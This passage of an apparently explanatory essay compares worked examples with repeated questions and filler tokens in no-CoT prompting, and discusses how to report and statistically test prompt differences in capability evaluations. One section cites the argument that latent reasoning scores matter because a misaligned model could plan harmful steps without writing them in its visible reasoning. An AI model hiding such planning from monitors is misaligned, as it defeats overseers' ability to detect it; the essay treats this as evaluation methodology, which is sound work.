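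Rating product reviews is a realistic task in which the rule is partly a convention. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 sorted Amazon reviews into five levels with 76.8% accuracy when given no examples and 91.3% when given 30. The text of a review doesn't determine whether it belongs at level three or level four, because that depends on how this set of reviewers used the scale. Thirty rated reviews provide some evidence of how they used it, which a second copy of the review does not.

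The benefit of worked examples can differ greatly between two tasks of the same form. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, tested open models on two Ukrainian-language tasks with seven labels each. Examples raised the average score of the ten models with usable results by 23.9 points on news topics but only 3.4 on court case outcomes.

Some of the gain on news must have come from examples showing the model the answer format. Mistral 7B scored 6.9% without examples and 54.4% with them. Random guessing among seven labels would score about 14%, so without examples the model probably gave many replies that matched no label. On court cases, no model scored above 42% even with examples. Ovcharov had cut each example to 300 characters, which is very little text for learning what decides a case.

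### Examples when the model writes out its reasoning

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) shows the effect of examples on format in chain-of-thought prompting. In one test, the examples came from a different subject than the questions. Multiple-choice common-sense examples helped a model substantially on multiple-choice algebra, but much less on MultiArith, where the answer is a number. Just prompting the model to reason step by step worked better in both cases.

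For recent models, worked examples may provide little more than the answer format on school mathematics. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that common grading scripts for GSM8K take the last number in a response as the answer. Without examples, models often put the answer in a LaTeX box, as instructed, and the script could pick up the wrong number. With eight examples, they ended their responses in a form the script could read, so the examples appeared to improve their reasoning. After Cheng and colleagues corrected the script, the zero-shot prompt did best.

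They confirmed this by replacing parts of the examples with "xxx" under the original script. Examples still helped without the question and the working, as long as they kept the closing phrase "So the answer is". Without that phrase as well, the score fell back to the zero-shot level.

Whether repetition could replace these examples would therefore depend on the script. Repeating the question would not change how the response ends under the original script. With the corrected script, strong models such as the larger Qwen2.5 models gained nothing from examples, so repetition had no gain to replace.

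Weaker and older models needed the content of the examples. Llama 2 7B, Qwen 7B and Llama 3.2 1B improved significantly with examples even under the corrected script, and Cheng and colleagues think the examples supplied steps that these models couldn't produce alone. The content mattered little for strong models. For Qwen2.5-72B, replacing half of the text in the examples with "XXX" made no significant difference.

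*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) similarly found, across a wider range of tasks, that adding examples barely changed which datasets benefited from written reasoning. The one exception was a set of puzzles about assigning people to teams, where the prompt's description of the final step was complicated and the examples made it clearer. Repeating a confusing description might help a little, but an example shows how to apply it.

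Cheng and colleagues also compared individual answers from Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. The model got 183 of the 1,319 problems wrong with no examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 problems were in both groups. Accuracy was almost the same for the two prompts, about 86%, yet on 183 problems only one of them led to a correct answer. Repeating the question and adding examples could likewise give equal scores but differ on just as many problems.

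### When examples lower the score

Some developers and researchers advise against examples for reasoning models. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) recommends zero-shot prompts for DeepSeek-R1 because examples degrade its performance on complex tasks. The Amazon result shows that examples don't degrade performance on every task, but *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning under altered versions of real-world rules, reports that a later version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% without examples and between 88% and 98% with them, depending on the rules. Adding examples lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's score from 89% to 67% under one set of rules, while Qwen2.5-72B stayed close to perfect.

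A model may copy from the examples instead of working on the new question. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) studied small models that accept images as well as text. In three of them, the first example caused 86–100% of the total accuracy loss, and the responses remained well formed. Prompt length can't explain such an early drop. Repeating the question might avoid this problem because it gives the model no example answers to copy.

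In two versions of another model, SmolVLM, by contrast, the first example caused at most 2% of the loss in accuracy. Accuracy then declined gradually, as longer prompts led to more malformed responses. Repetition also lengthens the prompt, so it could harm these models in the same way.

A small decline may also be noise. In Ovcharov's tests, Llama 3.3 70B was the only model that did worse with examples on both tasks. On news topics it fell from 58.3% to 55.9%, a difference of five answers out of 204. When Ovcharov blocked the last token of the prompt from attending to the examples, the score rose to 59.3%. Ovcharov concludes that the examples actively harmed the model, but that rise is only seven answers.

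Ovcharov's control for prompt length is more useful for comparing examples with repeats. Ovcharov replaced the examples with random text of equal length and measured how far each version moved the model's internal state from its zero-shot position. For Llama 3.3 70B, random text produced 79% of the shift that real examples did. Among the ten models, those that reacted more to the content of the examples also gained more accuracy from them (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.043), though the correlation falls to 0.50 without one influential model. Ovcharov didn't report accuracy with random text, so the control can't show whether length alone helped or hurt accuracy.

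When examples lower the score, repetition may well be the better choice, but it isn't doing the job of the examples.

### Knowing the kind of question in advance

Examples can help even when they reveal nothing about the particular problem. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed the names of fruits on a grid and gave a model a list of 48 to 80 fruits visited on a random walk between neighbours. The prompt then showed several pairs of fruits that were two steps apart in one direction. It ended with a new fruit, and the model had to name the fruit two steps away from it in the same direction. The model had to answer at once, and the fruit it scored highest was taken as its answer.

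Three Qwen3 models improved when the prompt began with examples from other grids, each with its own walk, pairs and answer. The fruits were in different places on every grid, so a model couldn't copy an answer from the examples. The examples helped even when their grids had a different shape.

To find out why, the researchers trained a simple readout, called a probe, to recover from the model's internal state which fruits were neighbours. It worked about equally well with no examples and with 32, so the model had already built a map of the grid without them. The researchers then erased the map from the internal state and, for comparison, erased an unrelated part of the same size. The extra damage from erasing the map was greater when the prompt had examples, so the examples had apparently made the model rely more on a map it already had. Matsutani and colleagues caution that this explains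 only part of the gain, and that the model may also have learned shortcuts such as ruling out certain fruits.

A full second copy of the prompt might provide some of the same help, as it did with the lists of names in the Google tests. Like examples from other grids, the first copy would put the purpose of the walk in context before the model processes the walk again. Repeating only the final line, with the new fruit, would not do this.

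### Gemini 3 Pro and the instruction to answer at once

In Greenblatt's tests, a response was invalid if the model reasoned. An instruction and a suitable start to the reply kept most models from doing so, but Gemini 3 Pro also needed examples. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt always gave it 20 because they greatly reduced how often it reasoned.

Repeating the question could not do this. Gemini gave many invalid responses to repeated fact questions even though the prompts still had those 20 examples, so repetition seems to have undone some of the examples' effect.

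With 20 examples and one copy of the question, Gemini scored 86.7% on the sums of two facts. With the question repeated, its score would have been lower if more than 13.3% of responses had been invalid, even if every valid answer had been correct.

Repeating the question raised Gemini's scores on both sets of mathematics problems, so repetition doesn't always disrupt the model. Greenblatt doesn't explain the difference. On questions asking for an element's name, Gemini also gave many invalid responses when the prompt had no filler, so repetition isn't the only cause of them.

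At temperature 0, Gemini consistently reasoned about Gao's harder question despite the examples. But at 0.3, when Greenblatt discarded responses with reasoning and tried again, Gemini was right 8 times out of 8. Greenblatt also found a longer opening for the reply that stopped Gemini from reasoning about this question, apparently without the need for examples, so the substitute for examples here was an opening rather than a repeated question.

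Claude Opus 4.5 needed examples much less for this purpose, because Greenblatt could begin its reply with "Answer:", which led it to answer immediately and in the right format. This may partly explain why repeating the question could replace examples on the sums of facts, since the instruction to add was already in the question.

### Where a repeated question should fail as a replacement

| What an example can convey | Can a repeat convey it? | Where repeats should fall short |
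|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Only by repeating an instruction about it | Strict grading of free text |
| Kind of question to expect | Yes, from the second copy onwards | Few tasks, if the repeat covers the whole prompt |
| Rule from question to answer | Only if the prompt already states it | Arbitrary codes, rating scales, unstated conventions |
| Answer at once | Only by repeating the instruction | Models whose reasoning the experimenter can't turn off |

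The choice of text to repeat therefore matters. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, the instruction to answer immediately appears once, above all the copies of the problem. If the examples follow the same template, a 10-shot prompt contains that instruction 11 times, and ten of those are followed by an immediate answer. Repeating the instruction along with the problem, as Leviathan and colleagues did, makes repetition more likely to replace examples, though Lavrenko's tests suggest the benefit is small.

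The coin-flip task from the EchoPrompt study doesn't fit neatly into the table, because only examples helped even though the question contains all the information needed to answer it. Perhaps the model could interpret each flip but learned to keep track of them all only from the examples. Repeating a question is evidently not always enough, even when the question is complete.

An experimenter could test the role of the rule with two versions of the sums of facts. The correct answer would be the total in one version and the total plus seven in the other, and only the examples would show that seven must be added. Repeating the question should raise accuracy in the first version but leave it near zero in the second, whereas examples should be able to help in both.

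## Explanations of the gain from repetition, set against the experiments

Repeating the question helped Claude Opus 4.5 both with and without examples in the prompt. With no examples, five copies of the question added 20 points on sums of two remembered facts, and adding ten examples to those copies gained only one more point. With ten examples in the prompt, extra copies still added 14 points on arithmetic and 6 on competition problems. A good explanation has to account for both gains and for why filler helped this model about as much as repetition did on the mathematics problems.

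Researchers and their readers have suggested four explanations. Except where noted, the evidence comes from models that had to answer at once.

### Four ways a repeated question could help

According to the second-reading explanation, repetition gets around causal attention, which keeps the model from using later words to represent earlier ones. In the second copy, the model can represent each word using the full question, and it then draws on these representations to answer. Examples can't fully replace this because they don't contain the question's details. But the model can infer from ten similar examples what kind of question is coming, so repetition might help less after them.

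According to the extra-room explanation, the wording of the added text hardly matters, so filler should help as much as repeats. Every token passes through the same layers, so each token after the question gives the model another place to recall a fact or work out part of a result. For the uranium question, the model could recall 92 at one position and 76 at another, then combine them at the answer. Examples come before the question, so the model can't use their tokens to work on it, and repeats should help equally with or without them.

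Repetition could instead make the task or the answer format clearer. Worked examples also do this, usually better, so this explanation predicts almost no gain from repeating the question once the prompt has ten examples. It also predicts no gain from filler, since counting to 300 doesn't clarify the task or the format.

A reader of Greenblatt's mathematics study suggested the fourth explanation, that the model takes the unusual prompt as a signal that a correct answer is expected. This could happen if similar prompts tended to come before careful answers in the training text. If so, the description of the filler should matter more than the filler itself. Ten examples with correct answers would presumably send a similar signal, leaving less for repeats to add.

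| Explanation | Gain from repeats after ten examples | Gain from filler | Where the extra text must go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reading | Smaller, but still there: agrees | Smaller than from repeats: agrees for some models | After the text it needs to draw on: agrees |
| Extra room | Same as without examples: unknown | Same as from repeats: agrees for some models | After the question: agrees |
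| Clearer task | Close to zero: disagrees | None: disagrees | Anywhere: untested |
| Signal | Smaller: unknown | Depends on how the prompt describes it: disagrees | Anywhere: disagrees |

Filler helped Opus 4.5 as much as repeats did, but only repeats clearly helped GPT-5.2 and Qwen3. Resolving the two unknowns in the first column would require a recent model's scores on the same questions under all four prompts.

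### What a second copy adds

Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, showed directly that when a text is repeated, early words in the second copy pick up information from words later in the text. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, which software can use to compare it with other texts. A causal model represents "She loves summer" identically in "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings". Springer and colleagues wrote each sentence twice and took what they called an echo embedding from the second copy.

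They tested this on the open model Mistral-7B with groups of sentences that began with the same words. Each group included a reference sentence, one whose ending paraphrased the reference's ending, and one whose ending had a different meaning. They compared only the representations of the shared opening, taken from the second copy of each sentence. The sentence with the paraphrased ending was typically closer to the reference. Since the openings were identical, the difference had to come from the endings.

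So even a small model can pass information back to early words without special training, but that isn't enough to improve its answers. In Shaier and colleagues' tests on factual questions, five copies of the question slightly lowered Mistral 7B's scores.

Ok and Lee linked this flow of information to accuracy by intervening inside models. In the better prompt order, with the passage before the answer options, they blocked the options from attending to the passage, and average accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. In the worse order, with the passage last, they replaced the options' internal states with those from the better order, and accuracy rose by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage, which has a similar effect using text alone, raised accuracy by 8.2 points.

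The blocking result probably exaggerates the effect. Blocking left accuracy 12 points below the score for the bad order, where the options can't use the passage either, so it must have done some other damage. The replacement result doesn't have this problem, because damage wouldn't raise accuracy. Results from older models such as BERT, in which every word can attend to every other, add further support. The order made practically no difference in these models (0.02 points, against 14.7 for causal models).

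This is strong evidence for second reading when a prompt puts words before the text they depend on. That problem is much smaller when the prompt asks for a sum of two facts. "Uranium" identifies the same element whatever comes after it, and the model can recall its atomic number, 92, without knowing that Euler is next.

### Third and later copies

Every word in the second copy already has access to the whole question, so it isn't obvious what a third copy could add. Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, worked out how access grows. With k copies, attention has k(k + 1)/2 blocks, each linking a copy to itself or to an earlier copy. In the k(k − 1)/2 blocks that link to an earlier copy, every word can draw on every other word. The share of such blocks is:

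(k − 1)/(k + 1)

The share is zero for one copy, a third for two and two thirds for five. It rises more and more slowly, as Opus 4.5's arithmetic scores did, but almost any benefit with diminishing returns would follow the same pattern.

Kukić and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models to label individual words, for example by marking which ones are names. All seven had their best average score with more than two copies of the input, and four did best with five. Repetition also worked better than removing the causal restriction so that words could attend directly to later words. If access to later words were the only benefit, removing the restriction should have worked about as well.

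The researchers suggest that further copies also increase the model's capacity to process each word, which is a version of the extra-room explanation. However, some of the margins over removing the restriction were under half a point. The models had also learned to process text with the restriction, so removing it may have disrupted them. Kukić and colleagues think models need fine-tuning to make full use of the added capacity, so the result may not carry over to ordinary prompting.

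### Repeating only some of the words

In *PARTREP*, repeating the least predictable tokens helped far more than repeating random or easily predicted ones. If repetition only gave the model more room for computation, the choice of tokens would not matter. For a question about farmers who hunted the local hawks, the method added fragments including "Wyoming", "chickens", "hunted", "mice" and "replace".

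Partial repetition needs 59.4% as much cache (the stored internal results that later tokens draw on) as full repetition. Qwen2.5-3B's average score was almost as high with partial repetition as with full repetition, but the average overstates how much of the gain partial repetition reproduces, because it also avoided a loss on MMLU. On the five benchmarks where full repetition helped, partial repetition kept about two thirds of the benefit.

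The second-reading explanation fits these results well, since processing words again in context may help most when the words are unpredictable. But part of the benefit could come from emphasis. The method introduces the selected words with "Pay attention to these key tokens:", which worked better than adding them without an introduction. In the printed example, the instruction about answer format also appears again after the selected words. These models could also write out their reasoning, so the results don't apply directly to the no-CoT setting.

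The paper also tested what happens when the model processes both copies but then loses access to the first. If the gain came entirely from the second copy, whose words are processed with the full question already available, losing the first should not lower accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed on MMLU and MedQA, but on GSM8K it fell from 87.3% to 76.6%, well below the 84.2% for a single copy. The researchers used different software for this test, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt that the gain comes only from the second copy.

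### Intermediate results in the filler

The best evidence for the extra-room explanation comes from measurements inside models processing filler. *Reading Between the Dots* measured where DeepSeek V3 directs its attention at the answer position. Without filler, 15.8% of that attention went to the question at one middle layer. With filler, only 3–4% went to the question and 13–18% went to the filler, which in turn attended to the question. Information about the question was therefore reaching the answer largely through the filler.

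To see what the filler positions contained, the researchers used a logit lens, which converts the model's internal state at any layer into the token it would currently predict. They applied it to sums of two atomic numbers followed by ten dots. The first atomic number was easiest to read at the first few dots, the second appeared later, and the total appeared just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both atomic numbers were still readable but the total was missing.

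A number can be readable at a dot without affecting the answer, so they also swapped internal states between questions. Suppose one question asks for silicon's atomic number plus 62 and another asks for Mozart's age at death plus 62. The researchers copied the cached states of 100 dots from one such question, the donor, into the model's run on the other. They then checked how highly the model ranked the donor's answer among possible next tokens:

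| Task | Rank before the swap | Rank after | Model gave the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recalled fact plus a number | 96th | 11th | 13% of cases |
| System of equations | 236th | 15th | 6.4% of cases |

The swaps therefore pushed the model strongly towards the donor's answer but seldom made it give that answer. On the equations, they changed about 35% of answers, and most of these changes made the answer wrong without producing the donor's.

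A narrower swap shows that particular dots matter. The researchers used 50 dots and two atomic numbers, varying one number and keeping the other fixed. Copying the whole filler region moved the donor's answer up by 70 places. Copying only the 12 positions where the varied number was readable moved the answer up by 65, and copying the other 41 moved it up by only 12.

Greater clarity or a signal that accuracy matters would not explain why the atomic number of a particular element is found at particular dots, so these experiments are good evidence that models do part of the calculation there. All the prompts had five examples, though, so the results are evidence about gains that remain when examples are given, not about the zero-shot gain. They also don't show whether a repeated question works like filler inside the model.

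### Why the content of the filler still matters

In the same study, counts and alphabets used as filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on single facts by about 10 points less when they were scrambled than when they were in order. A simple version of the extra-room explanation would predict the same gain from all filler.

Baherwani and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when Qwen3-235B counted the variables in short pieces of code. A list of animal names helped a lot, and Fibonacci numbers helped only a little. When the list was half animal names and half Fibonacci numbers, putting the animals first kept most of the gain, but putting the Fibonacci numbers first did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. Copying the early-layer states produced by the animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers recovered over 90% of the difference. The room for extra computation was about the same each time,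 so the model must have been making better use of some tokens than others.

The effect of model size is also puzzling. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions from adding characters such as spaces, dashes and full stops. Smaller models tended to gain most. In Greenblatt's tests, however, weak models gained almost nothing from filler, and in Google's padding control, full stops didn't help. If extra tokens help mainly models that can organise work across them, the gains in small models probably have another cause.

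### Can extra room help with a chain of steps?

Extra tokens give the model more room to work in parallel, which should help with a sum because the model can recall both numbers independently. It is less clear why they would help with a chain of lookups, where each lookup needs the result of the one before. A reader raised this objection on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, after Greenblatt had found gains on such questions. Extra tokens add positions but not layers, and only a token that the model writes itself can carry a result from the last layer back to the first.

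The reader offered two alternative explanations. Repeats could make the task more salient, which is close to the clarity explanation. Or the model could make many unreliable attempts at the whole chain in parallel and output the most common answer. More positions could allow more attempts, and the model would then output the right answer more often if it was more common than any particular wrong one.

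The equations in *Reading Between the Dots* also form a chain, and filler roughly doubled DeepSeek V3's score on them. The intermediate values appeared across the dots in the same layer order as they did at the answer position when the model solved the problem without filler. This suggests that filler spread the usual calculation over more positions without making it deeper. That would fit the idea that the model makes many attempts, but nobody has shown that it combines them by anything like a vote.

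Greenblatt also tested chains that didn't depend on memory, by including a table in the prompt for every lookup, such as the physics Nobel winner for each year. With repeats, Opus 4.5 answered perfectly on chains of two and three lookups and scored above 75% on chains of four. The model evidently has enough layers for several steps in a row, so when it has to remember the facts, the difficulty may be recalling each one early enough for the next step to use it. More positions could make that more reliable.

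### Promising filler without providing it

Greenblatt tested the signal explanation directly after the reader proposed it. The standard prompt told Opus 4.5 that filler would follow "to give you extra space to process the problem". If the model was responding to this hint, the hint should work without any filler. These are the results on the competition problems, with ten examples in every prompt:

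| What the prompt said | Filler present? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about filler | No | 45.2% |
| Filler will provide extra space | Yes | 51.1% |
| Nothing about filler | Yes | 50.4% |
| "Distractor tokens" will follow | Yes | 51.1% |
| Filler will provide extra space | No | 45.8% |

Promising filler without including it added 0.6 points, or about five problems out of 907, while unannounced filler added 5.2. Calling the filler a distraction did no harm. The wording therefore can't be the main reason filler helped, although an effect of two or three points could go unnoticed with this many problems.

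The control doesn't settle whether repeats without examples work by signaling that accuracy matters. The ten solved problems may already have signaled this, so the promise of repeats had nothing to add. A repeated question could also act as a signal in a way that a count to 300 doesn't. A closer test would announce five copies of a question, provide only one, and include no examples.

The results on mathematics problems also count against clarity as a general explanation, because ten solved problems presumably left little to clarify. Clarity could still matter when a prompt has no examples, and may involve more than the answer format. In Matsutani and colleagues' grid experiments, examples seemed to make models rely more on a map they had already built. Repeating a question might similarly lead a model to use facts it has already recalled.

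### When more copies do harm

None of the four explanations accounts for cases where extra copies lower a score. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, found that the effect of repetition can depend on where the model makes its prediction. Wang wrote a noun up to 30 times and measured how likely the model was to produce it next. Directly after the copies, the noun's probability rose with the number of copies, then levelled off. At the end of a new sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is", its probability typically rose to a peak and then fell. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was 22.3% after three copies and 6.5% after thirty.

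Wang found some decline of this kind in all 13 models tested. Replacing the copies with random words brought the noun's probability close to zero, so length did not explain the decline.

A repeated noun is very different from a repeated question, whose answer usually doesn't appear in the text. Opus 4.5 kept its full arithmetic gain with 40 copies, so the decline doesn't occur on every task. It may be more relevant to multiple-choice questions, where repeating the prompt repeats the right option along with the wrong ones.

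Wang also measured attention in three causal models and found that the total going to the copies grew with their number. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it rose from about 11% with three copies to 47% with thirty. That leaves less for the rest of the prompt, including any instructions or examples. The measurements show only that this increase and the decline occur together, but they suggest one way repetition could interfere with other parts of a prompt.

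### Why no single explanation covers both gains

The gain on sums of facts is larger than the gains on mathematics problems even when we compare odds. Five copies of the question tripled Opus 4.5's odds of a right answer on the sums, but multiplied them by only 1.7 on arithmetic and 1.3 on competition problems.

If repeating the question helps by adding clarity or acting as a signal, the repeats would already have supplied what examples provide. This would explain why examples raised the score on the sums by only one point once the question was repeated. But repeats should then have helped very little on the mathematics prompts, which all had ten examples.

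Second reading and extra room explain why repeats still help after ten examples, since the model can't start working on a question while it reads the solved problems that come first. But they don't explain why examples stop helping once the question is repeated. If examples help through a separate mechanism, their benefit should remain when repeats are added.

That difficulty disappears if examples never helped Opus 4.5 with the sums. Extra room alone could then explain both results, with a larger effect on sums because two separate facts are easy to recall in parallel. The missing score with ten examples and one copy, a(10, 1), therefore matters for explaining the gain as well as for determining whether repetition and examples can replace each other.

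### Two mechanisms acting together

Suppose that repeating the question makes the task clearer, as examples do, and also provides a second reading or extra room, which examples can't. If each effect multiplies the odds of a correct answer, the two factors must multiply to 3.0 on the sums of facts. If the effect that examples can't supply is as large there as on mathematics, a factor of 1.3 to 1.7, then clarity accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.7 to 2.4, and accuracy with examples alone should be between 76% and 81%.

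If extra room is the only mechanism and examples do nothing, prompts with examples should score about 65%, the same as the plain prompt. The two predictions differ by at least 11 points, and 300 questions are enough to tell them apart.

Other experiments also suggest that more than one mechanism is at work. When Baherwani and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B on multiplication without examples, filler still helped even though it couldn't use information from the question. Yet in prompts with examples, DeepSeek V3's filler held numbers specific to each question. For Qwen3, the kinds of filler that helped most without examples were harmful with ten, and vice versa. Extra room alone wouldn't produce that reversal. The results of restating the question in older models also fit two mechanisms, since on several tasks the gain shrank but didn't disappear when examples were present.

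The first objection is that an explanation with two adjustable factors can fit almost any three scores, so its fit to the three known scores is no evidence for it. The other findings come from different models and tasks, and those about Qwen3 and DeepSeek concern filler rather than repeated questions. They show that added text can work in different ways, but not that two of these ways are at work when Opus 4.5 reads a repeated question.

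Greenblatt's prompts for Opus 4.5 already made the task and the answer format clear, so it is also hard to say what repetition could have clarified. A change in attention might be a simpler explanation. Baherwani and colleagues suggest this for the gain that didn't depend on the question, and any text placed before the answer could have this effect. So far, though, this explanation doesn't clearly predict how large the gain should be with and without examples.

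Testing the sums of facts with filler and no examples would help decide between these possibilities. Greenblatt's zero-shot results for the sums cover repeats but not filler. If filler also raised Opus 4.5 from 65% to about 85%, extra room or a shift in attention would be enough to explain the gain. If filler raised it to only 70–76%, that would match the combination of clarity and extra room. If filler added nothing, the gain would have to come from the repeated words themselves.

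## Reporting prompt differences in capability evaluations

Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answers 60% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions when the prompt includes filler and 46% when it doesn't. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* opens with the 60% figure and 34% for three-hop questions. Greenblatt explains only two paragraphs later that each question was followed by filler, a count to 300.

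One reader commented that they had first assumed 60% was the score without filler. Greenblatt replied that mentioning filler would have complicated the opening, and that the higher score was "most representative" for judging the risk from misaligned models. Such a model might plan something harmful in steps that never appear in its written reasoning, and it will usually have some tokens available for this, so the relevant measure is the most it can work out without writing those steps down.

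This is a good reason to report the score with filler, but not to leave the score without filler until later. A count to 300 may also be a poor substitute for the text a model processes in ordinary use, since the content of filler matters for several models. Reporting "60% with filler, 46% without" would have served both readers who care about risk and readers who wanted to compare the result with earlier studies.

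A chart in the same post covers many models but shows only the best of three settings for each: filler, five repeats or neither. Neighbouring bars can therefore come from different prompts. Greenblatt labelled each bar with its setting if the bar was tall enough, so the chart may not show the setting for the weakest models.

### Upper estimates and like-for-like comparisons

To find out how well models can do with skilful prompting, an evaluator needs to try several prompts on each model and keep the one that works best. Comparing two models under the same conditions instead requires fixing the prompt in advance.

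The UK's AI Security Institute is mainly concerned with upper estimates of capability, because an evaluator who prompts a dangerous model badly will think it safer than it is. The institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation helped as much as training with five to twenty times the compute.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators always score different models' answers in the same way, but decide how far to standardise the prompts based on what they want to learn. Testing a model with a prompt that suits it badly reveals little about what it could do with a better one.

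Google's launch of Gemini in December 2023 shows what happens when a comparison mixes the two policies. Google announced that Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and set this beside 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. The GPT-4 score came from a prompt with five worked examples. For Gemini, Google had sampled 32 chains of thought per question and taken the most common answer if enough of them agreed, or else the model's single most likely response. Google's technical report also gave the two missing scores:

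| Prompt | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Lead for Gemini (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 |
| 32 chains of thought | 90.0% | 87.3% | +2.7 |
| As announced | 90.0% | 86.4% | +3.6 |

The test has about 14,000 questions, so leads of this size are far larger than chance would produce. GPT-4 scored higher when both models used one of the prompts, and Gemini scored higher when both used the other. Google's announcement printed the prompt beside each score, so readers could see that the prompts differed, but they needed the other two scores to find out how much the difference mattered.

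Using one repeat count for all models raises the same problem. Greenblatt gave every model ten copies of each arithmetic problem, but this suited Anthropic's models better than GPT-4.1. An evaluator who instead tunes the prompt for each model should try the same settings on all of them, so that no model gets a longer search.

Evaluators also have to specify what an upper estimate measures. The best no-CoT score among several prompts estimates how much a model can do without written reasoning. For most dangerous capabilities, the people to worry about would let the model reason, and repeating the question then usually raises scores much less.

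### What picking the best setting does to a score

Reporting the highest of several scores inflates the result even when the settings are equally good. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% with filler, with five repeats and with neither. On 300 questions, it might get 146, 150 and 157 right. An evaluator who keeps the best setting would report 52.3%, but that setting would average 50% on new questions.

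We can work out the average size of this error. The standard error of one score is √(0.5 × 0.5/300), or 2.9 points. The highest of three independent scores is on average 0.85 standard errors above the true value, and the highest of 20 is 1.87 above it. When all the prompts use the same questions, an easy set raises every score together, and only the variation that the scores don't share can inflate the maximum. If half of the variance is shared, the inflation shrinks by a factor of √0.5:

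| Equally good settings tried | Inflation, independent scores (points) | Inflation, half the variance shared (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

Choosing the best of three settings inflates a score little when one setting is much better than the others, because that setting will nearly always score highest anyway. Gemini's 14-point gain from filler is far too large to come from this choice. In Greenblatt's chart, the inflation is largest for the weak models, for which filler and repeats did almost nothing. At 5% accuracy on 300 questions, it would be about one percentage point. If anything, the chart therefore slightly understates how far recent models are ahead of older ones.

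The remedy is to choose the setting on one set of questions and report its score on another. Luck on the first set doesn't carry over, so the second score is an unbiased estimate of the chosen setting's performance. The International Network calls failure to separate the two sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using a few questions for manual exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the reported score.

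With 300 questions and three settings, that split would do more harm than good. It would avoid an inflation of about two points but leave only 60 to 90 questions for the final score, which would then have a standard error of 5 to 6 points. The guidance describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tuning questions is what matters. With 3,000 generated arithmetic problems, an evaluator could tune on 600 and use the other 2,400 for a final score accurate to about a point.

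If the question set is small, an evaluator can use every question for both choosing the setting and scoring it. To do this, the evaluator splits the set in half, chooses a setting on each half and scores it on the other. The average of the two scores has no selection bias, but if the halves favour different settings, it describes the evaluator's procedure rather than any single prompt. However the set is split, the worked examples must come from outside the questions used for scoring.

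### Testing two prompts on the same questions

Most questions are too easy or too hard for a change of prompt to matter. A paired test ignores these and looks only at the questions where the two prompts gave different results. Here are invented counts for 400 questions, with ten examples in every prompt:

| Invented counts | One copy right | One copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies right | 190 | 30 |
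| Five copies wrong | 12 | 168 |

The model scores 220 out of 400 (55%) with five copies of the question and 202 (50.5%) with one. If we treated these as scores on two separate sets of questions, the difference of 4.5 points would have a standard error of 3.5 points and a p-value of about 0.20, so we couldn't distinguish it from chance.

McNemar's test uses only the 42 questions in the off-diagonal cells. Repeats corrected b = 30 answers and spoiled c = 12. If repetition made no difference, each of the 42 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin flip. The test statistic is

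(b − c)²/(b + c) = 18²/42 = 7.7

An exact calculation gives the chance of 42 coin flips splitting 30 to 12 or more unevenly as 0.008. The standard error of the difference also falls:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √(42 − 0.81)/400 = 1.6 points

Pairing helps because a question's difficulty affects the scores under both prompts and cancels out when we subtract one from the other. To get an equally small standard error with different questions for each prompt, we would need about 1,900 per prompt instead of 400 shared ones.

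The advantage of pairing depends on how many answers change. If repeats had corrected 100 answers and spoiled 82, the totals would still be 220 and 202, but the p-value would be about 0.2, no better than without pairing. Readers can't recover the paired result from two accuracies, so a report should give b and c as well. These counts also show whether a technique consistently helps or mostly changes which questions the model gets right.

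McNemar's test compares two prompts, while the interaction involves four. The same principle still works. For each question, let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and calculate

D = y(10, 5) − y(10, 1) − y(0, 5) + y(0, 1)

The mean of D over all n questions is the interaction I as a proportion, and multiplying it by 100 gives percentage points. Its standard error is the standard deviation of D divided by √n. This accounts for the pairing between all four prompts.

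Both methods treat each answer as fixed, although a model may answer differently the next time, even at temperature 0. The International Network attributes part of this variation to the way providers process requests in batches. With several runs per question, an evaluator can replace each y with the share of runs that were right and calculate D as before. Alternatively, an evaluator can fit a mixed-effects model, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied this approach to results from 22 models and three benchmarks, and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. This approach can also estimate the interaction in log-odds, which reduces the distortion from ceilings.

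### What current guidance covers

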